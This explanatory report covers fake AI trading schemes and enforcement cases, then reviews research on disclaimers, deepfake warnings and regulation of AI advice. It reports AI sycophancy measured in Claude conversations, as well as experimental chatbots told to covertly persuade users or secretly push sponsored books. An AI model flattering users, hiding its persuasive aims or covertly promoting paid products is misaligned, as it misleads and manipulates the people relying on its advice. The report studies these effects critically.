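In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' personal data to predict which companies would succeed, but it had not built that system. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Both were real, SEC-registered firms, so they belong with sellers who make false claims about a real service.

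The larger American cases since then mostly concern AI or trading that did not exist:

| Seller | Claim | Money taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Fruits, Las Vegas | Bots that traded options automatically | $4.7 million from over 140 investors | Settled with the SEC |
| Morocoin, two other platforms and four clubs | Trading signals from AI | At least $14 million | SEC sued in December 2025 |
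| Privvy Investments, Texas | AI bots with guaranteed profits of over 100% in as little as 21 days | $12.3 million | SEC sued in May 2026 |
| Cryptoaiml | AI signals with "98% accuracy" | $12.5 million from over 300 investors | SEC sued in September 2026 |

Bloomberg Government's *Vegas Firm's Options Trading Bots Didn't Really Exist, SEC Says* (2025) reports that 5 Fruits spent most of the money on its owners' personal expenses and payments to earlier investors. Finance Magnates reported the settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) covers the Privvy allegations, and Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) covers the Cryptoaiml allegations. In a smaller case, a Florida court ordered former Algo Capital executive John Fortini to pay over $1.3 million and banned him from trading, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Secures Court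 Order Requiring Florida Resident To Pay Over $1.3 Million* (2026).

A court victory may not bring any money back. One of the Morocoin clubs, AI Investment Education Foundation, lost a separate case by default over false statements in an SEC filing, according to the SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026). By the time the SEC sued over the main scheme, Washington State had dissolved three of the seven companies and the money had gone overseas.

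The number of cases is also a poor guide to the amount of fraud. The law firm Foley & Lardner observed in *CFTC、並行する暗号資産訴訟で数百万ドルの判決を獲得* (2025) that new CFTC enforcement had almost stopped that year and that the SEC had slowed down too.

Police outside the United States have brought some of the clearest cases. In April 2025, Spanish police announced that they had arrested six people over a scheme that used deepfake adverts to take about €19 million from 208 victims. The same month, ASIC announced an Australian court order to close 95 companies that it suspected of helping online investment scams look legitimate. In Britain, a victim lost £250,000 after a fake AI investment advert led them to a WhatsApp contact, who gained remote access to their computer and kept demanding payments (Love Ballymena, *Victim loses £250,000 after fake AI investment advert builds web of deception*, 2026).

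### How much of the loss involves AI?

Americans reported $8.65 billion in investment fraud losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $6.57 billion in 2024 and $4.57 billion in 2023. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the 2025 losses, or about 7%.

That share could be too low or too high. The FBI thinks many victims don't realize that AI was involved, since a good deepfake goes unnoticed. But a victim of a fake trading bot may mention AI only because the seller advertised it, so the figure can include frauds in which AI was just a sales claim. The share is therefore a better measure of how often victims mention AI than of how much harm AI causes.

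British reports of investment fraud that mentioned suspected AI use rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, according to *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*, an FCA announcement reprinted by Actuarial Post. Some of that increase may be due to greater public awareness of deepfakes. Even the higher number is under 3% of the 34,673 investment fraud reports that police received in 2025.

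Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) puts investment fraud losses at £879.8 million. Banks counted less, £221.5 million according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026), because their figure covers only cases in which customers authorized a bank transfer to a criminal. Police reports rose 31% in a year and the banks' figure rose 40%.

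### Why buyers can't easily test a profit claim

A fake platform can display any result, so its trading record is useless as evidence, and even a genuine record can mislead.

Suppose a seller writes 1,000 programs that trade at random. Each makes 100 trades, with an even chance of winning and no costs. Most win about 50 times, but about 28 programs win 60 or more by luck, and there is an 83% chance that at least one wins 65 or more. If one does, the seller can delete the others and advertise it as an AI that is right at least 65% of the time. Every trade in its record happened, but it will probably win only about 50 of its next 100 trades.

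Buyers can't rely on seeing predictions come true in real time either. A seller could message 3,200 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall, then continue only with those who received the correct prediction. After five rounds, 100 people will have seen five correct predictions in a row. AI makes it easy to write each recipient a personal message.

An honest seller whose program has a small advantage would have trouble proving it. By the usual statistical standards, telling a program that wins 52% of the time from one that guesses would take about 3,900 even-odds trades. At one trade per working day, that is about 15 years. A real advantage may also shrink as more people buy the program, because their trades move the price.

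Trading costs make the test harder to pass. If each trade costs 0.1% of the amount traded, a program with no advantage that trades its whole balance five times a day will lose about 71% of it on average in a year of 250 trading days. The seller still makes money if it charges a subscription or earns commission.

The most extravagant claims are easier to reject. Privvy allegedly promised to double money every 21 days, which would turn $1,000 into about $170 million in a year, and a seller who could do that would not need customers. To judge a more modest claim, a buyer needs the results of every account over the whole period, after costs. European CFD firms publish a simple version of this, the percentage of retail accounts that lose money, but sellers of trading software generally publish nothing similar.

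### Labels, risk warnings and registration checks

The usual protections work differently for each type of seller:

| | AI label | Risk warning | Registration check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with no real trading | Criminals leave it off deepfakes, and on the product it repeats the sales pitch | Describes market losses when the danger is theft | Exposes some sellers, but others fake or misuse registrations |
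| Real service with false claims | May itself be false, and reveals nothing about profits | True, but competes with a promise of profit | A registered firm passes |
| Licensed service that uses AI | Informs customers how the firm makes decisions | Can help if it is specific | Confirms that the firm must follow the rules |

People overestimate their ability to spot a fake, so a label on a deepfake advert would be useful if criminals obeyed the rule to add one. In the FCA's survey, 62% of adults thought they could identify an investment scam that used AI, but only 49% thought they could tell whether a recording of a well-known person was fake. An "AI" label on the trading product itself could even help the seller. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% of surveyed investors and would-be investors aged 18 to 40 trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and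 radio.

A standard risk warning would not have helped Morocoin's customers, whose money never reached a market. It would not have corrected Delphia's claim either, because a customer who accepts that investments may fall can still choose a firm for AI it doesn't have. The warning is most useful with a licensed service, where the main danger is that investments lose value or fees consume the gains.

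Registration checks look more promising, because a customer can consult a source that the seller doesn't control. In Britain, the FCA's Firm Checker website shows which firms the regulator has authorized and lists some that it knows are operating illegally. In the FCA's survey, only 38% of under-35s said they would check whether a firm was authorized before investing, compared with 73% of over-65s, although younger people were more likely to think they had seen an AI-generated investment promotion.

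Some people ask why a firm isn't registered but accept a bad answer. Which?'s *Investment scams surge* describes how Kate asked KnightPips, a supposed trading firm, why the FCA had not registered it. The firm replied that it couldn't register because it traded in US dollars, and she then tried to send it £17,000.

American registrations are easier to misuse, because companies can file some official forms without anyone approving the business. Romero reports that Cryptoaiml filed a notice with the SEC and registered with the Treasury's financial crimes agency within 14 days of incorporating, then displayed both as proof that the SEC had certified it. The SEC alleged that the executive named on Cryptoaiml's form does not appear to exist. In August 2026 the SEC charged 38 more entities with filing false forms that made them look like legitimate advisers, according to its *False Forms ADV Filings*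 (2026). Until the SEC removed those filings from its website, a careful investor who searched for one of these names could have found an official document that seemed to confirm the entity was legitimate.

Criminals also impersonate legitimate firms that would pass a customer's checks. Cryptoaiml's operators allegedly posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a real trading firm, and copied his biography from its website. To catch this, a customer has to contact the firm using details from the regulator's register, as the FCA advises. Criminals also impersonate the FCA itself. People reported 10,379 such scams in 2024, and 991 of those people had handed over money.

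### What has reduced losses?

The most encouraging evidence for warnings comes from Operation Level Up, in which the FBI contacts people who appear to be victims of an ongoing crypto investment scam. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. It stopped one victim from withdrawing $750,000 from a retirement account and another from selling her house to invest $500,000.

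The savings are an estimate of what victims would otherwise have sent, and there was no comparison group of victims whom the FBI did not contact, so the figure could be too high even if the effect is large. But unlike a line on a website, these warnings concern one person's own account, come from someone with no stake in the sale, and arrive while there is still money to save. They also reach few people, and the estimated savings equal about 3% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to crypto investment fraud that year.

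A personal warning can fail if the victim is deeply involved. A 68-year-old man in Singapore put about $40,000 into an "AI Robot" product in November 2025 and then tried to borrow from his son, who told him it was a scam. He went on to lose $70,000 in total, according to AsiaOne's *Elderly man loses $70k to fake 'AI Robot' investment scheme* (2026). His supposed returns had risen sharply, which seemed to contradict his son's warning.

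Even if a victim isn't persuaded at once, delaying a payment gives them time to have doubts, as Kate did when the salesman claimed that her £17,000 had not arrived. She contacted her bank, which stopped the payments, and she lost only £200. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate.

Banks can sometimes recover money after it has left a customer's account. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases of fraud, and they froze 58% of it. Few of these cases seem to involve investment scams. Among victims aged 60 and over, investment fraud made up 64 of the 642 cases, while technical support scams and account takeovers made up 360. About 84% of reported investment fraud losses involved crypto, and a bank can't freeze crypto after it has reached a criminal's wallet. A delay before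 the customer buys the crypto is therefore likely to be more useful than a freeze afterward.

The money that British customers sent to investment fraudsters reached a record in 2025, so the losses give no clear sign that payment rules have worked. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims whom criminals trick into making a domestic transfer to another bank, which also gives the banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. But Which? (2026) pointed to sharp increases in fraud through transfers within the same bank and transfers abroad, neither of which the refund rule covers. This suggests that the rule made fraud harder where it applied and that criminals moved to other routes, much as binary options sellers moved offshore. Better fraud detection by some banks could also explain part of the pattern.

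Advert checks act earlier, before a customer meets the seller. Since 2021 Google has generally required firms that advertise financial services in Britain to show that the FCA has authorized them. Google reported a marked fall in complaints about scam adverts, but it gave no figures and had an interest in the policy's success. Fraudsters could also move to other sites. In an FCA (2026) survey, a third of British adults said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. Not all of those promotions were frauds, and respondents did not have to show that AI was used.

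## Do disclaimers and labels protect people who take AI advice?

Morocoin's customers paid for AI trading signals that did not exist. Far more people take advice from real AI products, mostly general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and much of that advice is good. Warnings are therefore harder to get right for AI advice than for binary options, where scaring off every customer would have saved most of them money. Someone who ignores a correct answer because of a warning is worse off, so to protect people, a warning has to make them doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

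About half of American adults use chatbots, 20% use them for medical advice, and 10% use them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. KFF (2026), an American health policy organization, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. Fewer adults ask AI about money. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup survey in which three quarters of Americans had looked for financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those, or about one adult in seven, had asked an AI tool.

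Without a chatbot, many of these people would not consult a professional. Among Americans who looked for financial guidance, 73% did their own internet research and 32% used a financial adviser. About a fifth of those who used AI for health information told KFF that the cost of seeing a doctor or nurse was a major reason, and a similar share said the same about not having a regular one.

### How good is the advice?

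*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment with 46 doctors whose work includes skin conditions. The AI model had answered about 86% of the eligible questions correctly. Its help made the doctors more accurate, but they also accepted some of its wrong answers. Patients know less than doctors, so they probably find these errors even harder to spot.

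Someone who asks 20 questions of that difficulty has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if the errors are independent. Repeated trading also made a loss nearly certain for binary options customers, but about 17 of the 20 AI answers would be correct on average, and the person may have had no better source. Accuracy varies by question. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* cites studies in which chatbots' health answers often departed from clinical guidelines.

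AI financial advice generally follows the textbook but often doesn't suit the individual. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that chatbots' guidance broadly agreed with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and invest as they age. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) summarizes earlier research similarly, but adds that models are less reliable when planning depends on a household's circumstances. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that leading models based their investment recommendations mainly on clients' stated risk tolerance and gave little weight to age, income or how soon clients would need the money. A 30-year-old saving for retirement and a 64-year-old who needs the money next year could get similar portfolios if both say they are comfortable with risk.

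*AI Financial Advice* found that AI guidance varied with the user's gender, financial knowledge and experience with AI. Users can't easily detect this, because each answer looks reasonable and they see only their own. To notice the difference by gender, a woman would have to ask the same question again while presenting herself as a man.

Even a chatbot that is usually right can mislead people by stating an error confidently, telling them what they want to hear, or steering them toward a company that pays the chatbot's owner.

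### Do disclaimers help people reject wrong answers?

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) is the most careful test. The researchers gave 400 Americans logic questions from the law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered on their own, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers made sure that about half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. Some participants saw a line below the advice that began "Remember to verify this information". Others saw the model's less certain words highlighted, or an explanation that left them to work out the answer themselves.

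The table covers the logic questions on which participants first disagreed with the AI:

| What participants saw | Followed the AI when its advice was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Explanation without the answer | 58% | 63% |

The disclaimer was the only measure that clearly improved people's judgment about when to trust the advice. Highlighting made them more skeptical of all advice, including the correct half. That does little harm when half the advice is wrong, but much more when most of it is right. If the chatbot were right in nine out of ten of these disagreements, the table's figures imply that people would make the better choice 64% of the time with plain advice, about 70% with the disclaimer and 53% with highlighting. This is a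 rough illustration, because the drop from 66% to 52% could be due to chance.

The disclaimer succeeded elsewhere but not with the bean jars, where no measure improved people's overall judgment. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that appears with every answer. Their participants saw it four times, while a regular chatbot user might see it thousands of times.

Evidence from medical advice is weaker and less encouraging. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short conversations in which a chatbot gave medical advice. Seven of the chatbot's replies carried a disclaimer. People who saw a disclaimer were more inclined to seek a second opinion in some cases but not in others. The researchers did not vary the disclaimers independently of the advice, so the comparison can't isolate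 their effect.

Their results on wrong advice are more worrying. Only 11% of participants accepted inaccurate advice on heartburn and 17% on a child's high fever, but 27% accepted it on chest pain and 36% on a headache with disturbed vision. Chest pain can be an emergency, so accepting wrong advice about it could do serious harm. The researchers, not doctors, decided which advice was accurate.

Many people think they don't need help judging a chatbot's answers. In KFF's survey, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true health information from false in what a chatbot told them. Among those who used AI for health information at least monthly, the figure was 69%.

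### Disclaimers have mostly disappeared

Chatbots add medical disclaimers to their answers much less often than they used to, and by 2025 most models gave none. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

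Sharma and colleagues counted only disclaimers within answers, not the general reminder that services such as ChatGPT have displayed around the conversation, which Bo and colleagues imitated. People are most likely to stop noticing a permanent reminder, because it looks the same whether they ask about chest pain or a cake recipe.

Sharma and colleagues want firms to bring disclaimers back and adapt them to the medical context of each answer. This fits the evidence better than simply restoring the old disclaimers. A disclaimer on advice about chest pain could tell the user to call an ambulance, which is useful even if the rest of the answer is wrong. The experiments so far mostly tested general wording, so nobody knows how much better a specific disclaimer would work.

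### Can a warning counter flattery?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them even when they are wrong. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, measured it in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a study based on about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. The company used an automatic classifier to find conversations in which people asked for personal guidance and to check them for sycophancy. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier may have missed subtler cases.

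Relationship advice is especially vulnerable to sycophancy because the chatbot hears only one side of a quarrel. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label would help. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable. Some saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout, and a comparison group saw none. The first banner only identified the chatbot as an AI. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

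The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, by between a tenth and a fifth of the typical spread between individuals. However, people who saw these warnings were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologize or make amends, as people who saw no banner. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on how right people felt, but a large one is very unlikely.

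A user can therefore learn that a chatbot flatters people and still believe its flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others but not on themselves. The warnings also did not reduce users' feeling that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and that feeling may be how flattery persuades.

Changing the chatbot seems to work better than adding disclaimers or labels. Anthropic used its findings to train later models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The improvement also spread to other subjects. This is the company's own measurement, but it measures the flattery directly rather than people's opinion of it. Companies also have a commercial incentive to keep the flattery, because users tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

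### What if people know that an AI wrote it?

AI labels might protect people better against ordinary arguments than against flattery, which works partly because it concerns the user personally. That could be true if people trust machines less than human experts, but early studies had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one experiment in which people found the same arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human label, and another in which AI authorship made little difference.

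*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the argument to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Older people reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

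Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested something closer to the notice that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires. In the week before Article 50 took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about a policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them and hide that aim.

| What people saw | Average change in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
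| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed even though almost everyone remembered it. It added no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Showing people the chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence on them, and they argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

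This is the best evidence in favor of disclosure for AI products, and it suggests that people need to know what a chatbot has been instructed to do, not just what it is. It may also explain why the flattery warnings had so little effect. They described something the chatbot "may" do, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the actual instructions for the conversation they were about to have. The topics also differed, and an argument about public policy is easier to discount than praise for one's own behavior.

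A real company would be less forthcoming than the researchers were. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a firm could misreport its purpose, so they want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. The disclosures might also become less effective as people got used to them.

### Are people still influenced by a video they know is fake?

A fake video of a doctor or a famous investor can give advice too, and the EU requires a label on deepfakes. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested what happens when viewers get one. In one of their three experiments, Americans watched a fictional official confess to taking a bribe, in either a real recording of an actor or a deepfake. The table shows how many concluded from the video that he was guilty:

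| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% |
| A general warning that deepfakes exist | 62% | 82% |
| A warning that this video is a deepfake | 47% | 66% |

Only 10% thought him guilty when they watched a version in which background noise drowned out the confession. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Much of the remaining influence was on viewers who accepted the warning. In the other two experiments, at least half of those who said they believed the video was fake still relied on it to judge guilt.

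Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some of their participants may have treated the story as fiction, as a film audience knows who the murderer is without thinking the film is real. Someone deciding whether to send money might also take a warning more seriously than a volunteer judging an invented official. But a larger British experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. About 1,000 people were shown a fake witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run, and a warning reduced belief in the accusation without eliminating it.

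When the researchers falsely labeled the real recording a deepfake, belief in it fell from 90% to 66% (right-hand column of the table). A criminal could discredit a genuine warning from a bank or regulator in the same way.

### Do people notice paid recommendations?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book using either a search engine or one of five leading AI models. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be sponsored 20% of the time. Afterward, they asked participants whether the system had favored any books, and which ones. The last column shows the average share of the books people named that really were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

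| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them secretly | 41% | 10% |

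The chatbot was nearly three times as effective as the search engine at selling sponsored books. Labels and an advance warning lowered its success rate by less than six percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows a drop of about twelve points. Even with the labels, most people failed to identify the promoted books. Secret promotion was harder to notice but sold fewer books, so a firm that wanted to avoid detection would give up some revenue.

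Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so the books were probably as good as the others, and a reader who ignored the labels may have lost nothing. A lender or insurer that pays for recommendations, however, has to recover the cost and may charge customers more. People might also pay closer attention to labels when choosing a mortgage. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share of people who preferred their book to a $1 bonus fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books. This included the group that had seen the labels, so the labels had evidently left out something those readers wanted to know.

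Companies that once described advertising in chat as a "last resort" are already experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots, according to Salvi and colleagues. The usual online disclosure, a "Sponsored" label next to the product, works tolerably in search results, where the advert is separate from everything else. In a conversation, the chatbot that answers the question can also praise the advertiser's product, and a label on the product doesn't show which sentences the payment influenced. Putting sponsored books first hardly changed what people chose, but instructing the chatbot to promote them changed their choices a great deal. An advert beside an independent answer is therefore much less concerning than a payment that shapes the answer, though both could carry the same label.

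The law does not clearly separate the two, and Article 50 doesn't require firms to disclose paid recommendations.

### What a human adviser owes a client

Some human advisers have a fiduciary duty, a legal or professional obligation to act in the client's best interest. An adviser with this duty can't recommend a worse fund because it pays a higher commission. The duty requires more than disclosing a conflict of interest. Disclosure can leave clients worse off if advisers then feel free to exaggerate.

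The CFP Board, which certifies American financial planners, compares them with AI in its summary of Morga's *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance* (2026). It argues that AI can't fulfill the fiduciary duty its planners have because AI lacks a complete understanding of a person's finances, goals and circumstances. The board has an interest in this argument, since AI competes with its planners, and a chatbot could ask about all of these things. A stronger objection to AI advice is that leading models made little use of clients' age and income when they had them. More information also wouldn't create a fiduciary duty, which a company has to accept or the law has to impose.

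Only 3% of American adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise on managing money, according to a Gallup survey reported by Morga (2026). This general distrust protects people from some bad advice, but it also makes them ignore good advice, and it doesn't help them recognize which recommendation a sponsor paid for.

### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

Authorities can also act against a firm's promises instead of requiring a notice on its product. DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. According to an FTC letter, the company also falsely claimed that it could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the owner's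 email address.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace any professional. It also had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features, according to the FTC's case summary.

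The ban on unsupported claims protects customers who never read a warning, because it removes the false promise that a disclaimer would otherwise have to correct. The company also has to produce evidence for its claims, whereas a customer would need legal training to judge the quality of a contract or letter. The SEC took a similar approach to Delphia's claims about its investment AI.

The DoNotPay case also shows the limits of this approach. The case came at least a year after the affected customers had signed up, so the notice reached them too late to influence that decision. The order also covers only the company's claims. A general chatbot that drafts the same flawed contract without promising to replace a lawyer would not break a rule like this one, even if the user relied on it just as much.

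## Which rules could protect AI users where disclosure does not?

The FTC's order against DoNotPay limited what the company could claim but did not require it to change its product. Stronger rules would change the product, restrict who can buy it, or make someone other than the user pay for the harm. Financial regulators turned to such rules after finding warnings inadequate. In 2019, when ASIC argued that disclosure should no longer be the default protection, it cited a public inquiry into misconduct at Australian financial firms. Most of the inquiry's recommendations (more than 50) concerned how firms behave. ASIC wanted firms to measure what happened to their customers and share responsibility for it.

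### Removing the seller's gain from harm

A seller that gains nothing from a customer's loss has little reason to hide a warning. ESMA relied on this idea when it exempted fully hedged providers from its binary options ban. It also banned trading bonuses, but there is little evidence of what that ban achieved by itself. American limits on credit card fees are a better guide because they measurably cut what borrowers paid.

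An AI companion company gains when users spend more time with its product and grow attached to it, so an equivalent rule would limit designs that prolong use. The European Commission proposed one on 11 November 2026 in the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some AI interactions. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience.

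Like a warning, an off switch protects only people who act on it, and a companion's most attached users are probably the least likely to look for it. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy law. An opt-in rule would be stronger, though American banks got around one by pressing customers to agree to overdrafts. A companion could press harder by asking its user in a hurt voice for permission to send messages. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Article 29 of the proposal addresses this kind of evasion by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

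The main objection to limits on engagement is that people enjoy engaging products, and no regulator can say how much enjoyment is too much. That is a good reason not to cap adults' hours of use, but a weaker objection to a rule against pressuring users to stay after they say goodbye, because those users have already stated what they want. Under the proposed act, the choice to continue using a service would count as a commercial decision, so an AI companion that pressures someone to stay could break the act's general ban on manipulative interfaces even if the user buys nothing.

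### Selling only to suitable users

One model is Australia's design and distribution obligations, which require financial firms to define a product's target market and sell within it. Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, is broader. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including fair value and communications they can understand, and to monitor whether customers get those outcomes.

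The Australian duty gave ASIC a rule it could enforce against CFD firms, but most of them did not apply it well until ASIC tested their sign-up questions. The effect of the Consumer Duty is harder to measure because it applied to the whole retail market at once, leaving no similar group of customers to compare.

An AI version of this rule would make a companion firm state, for example, that its product suits adults who want company but not someone in a mental health crisis. The firm would then have to act when a user no longer fits. It would have more to go on than a CFD firm, which learns about a customer from a short form, because users tell a companion about their lives every day. An AI financial adviser could likewise refuse to suggest a portfolio until it knew when the client needed the money. It would then have to use the answer, which leading models often fail to do.

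A firm must examine users closely to judge whether a product suits them, which creates a privacy problem. The Digital Fairness Act mostly avoids this problem. Its limits on personalized prices, for instance, protect minors and vulnerable people only when the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer belongs to one of those groups, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sellers do not have to collect more data to find out, so they can benefit from not knowing. A better rule for AI companions would cover information that the firm already uses. A company that analyzes conversations to predict who will cancel can also analyze them for signs of distress.

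Lawmakers also have to decide who counts as vulnerable. The proposal includes people in a "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that someone's situation can make them vulnerable, not only age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high, because ordinary loneliness or exhaustion can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Her objection is especially strong for AI companions, whose makers sell to lonely people in particular.

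### Making firms prove that users understand

Lauren Willis proposes testing real customers and holding the firm responsible if too many are confused. This would suit paid recommendations well. In the e-book experiment, people whose chatbot labeled its sponsored books still scored only 35% when asked to identify them. If a regulator required 80%, a company with that result would fail and would have to find a better remedy than a label, such as moving adverts out of the answer. The test need not be expensive, because a random sample of 400 users would usually give a result within about five percentage points of the true figure.

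Firms could try to coach users before a test, so the regulator would have to choose the sample and write the questions. A firm could also raise its score by turning away people who find the product hard to understand, such as those who read poorly. That would have been a benefit with binary options, but with a health chatbot it could exclude people who have no doctor to ask.

Improving users' understanding is also the wrong goal for some harms. People who read that a chatbot might flatter them believed the flattery anyway, and most companion users know they are talking to a machine. Willis also allows for testing whether customers use a product in a way that suits their circumstances. A companion firm could understand its users perfectly and still fail that test, but to apply it, a regulator would need to know how those users were doing.

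### Making firms pay for harm

Liability lets people recover money from a firm that harms them, which gives the firm a reason to prevent the harm. Regulators don't have to foresee which product features will be dangerous. Britain's refund rule for fraudulent bank transfers follows a similar principle, and it seems to have made fraud harder where it applied.

In the United States, families have sued AI companion companies under ordinary liability law, and the lawsuits may have helped push Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and the injury can be psychological if it is medically recognized. The directive does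 not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who lost their savings by following a chatbot's advice.

The main obstacle to liability is proving what caused the harm. A court can establish that a broker refused a customer's withdrawal, but a person in despair usually has several troubles, and a chatbot may have made them worse, better or neither. The directive eases this by letting courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Even so, few people will sue over a slight increase in loneliness over a year. Liability is also nearly useless against sellers of fake trading bots, who disappear with the money as Spot Option's partners did.

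### Age limits

An age limit excludes a whole group, so companies don't have to judge each customer. New York lawmakers unanimously gave final passage to such a bill, S 9051, in June 2026. It prohibits companies from offering companion chatbots to under-18s and allows fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would restrict children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social media and video platforms (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). For chatbots open to minors, it would regulate the design instead. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the main duties in Article 14. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".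 By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Social networks and games could not turn on a built-in chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

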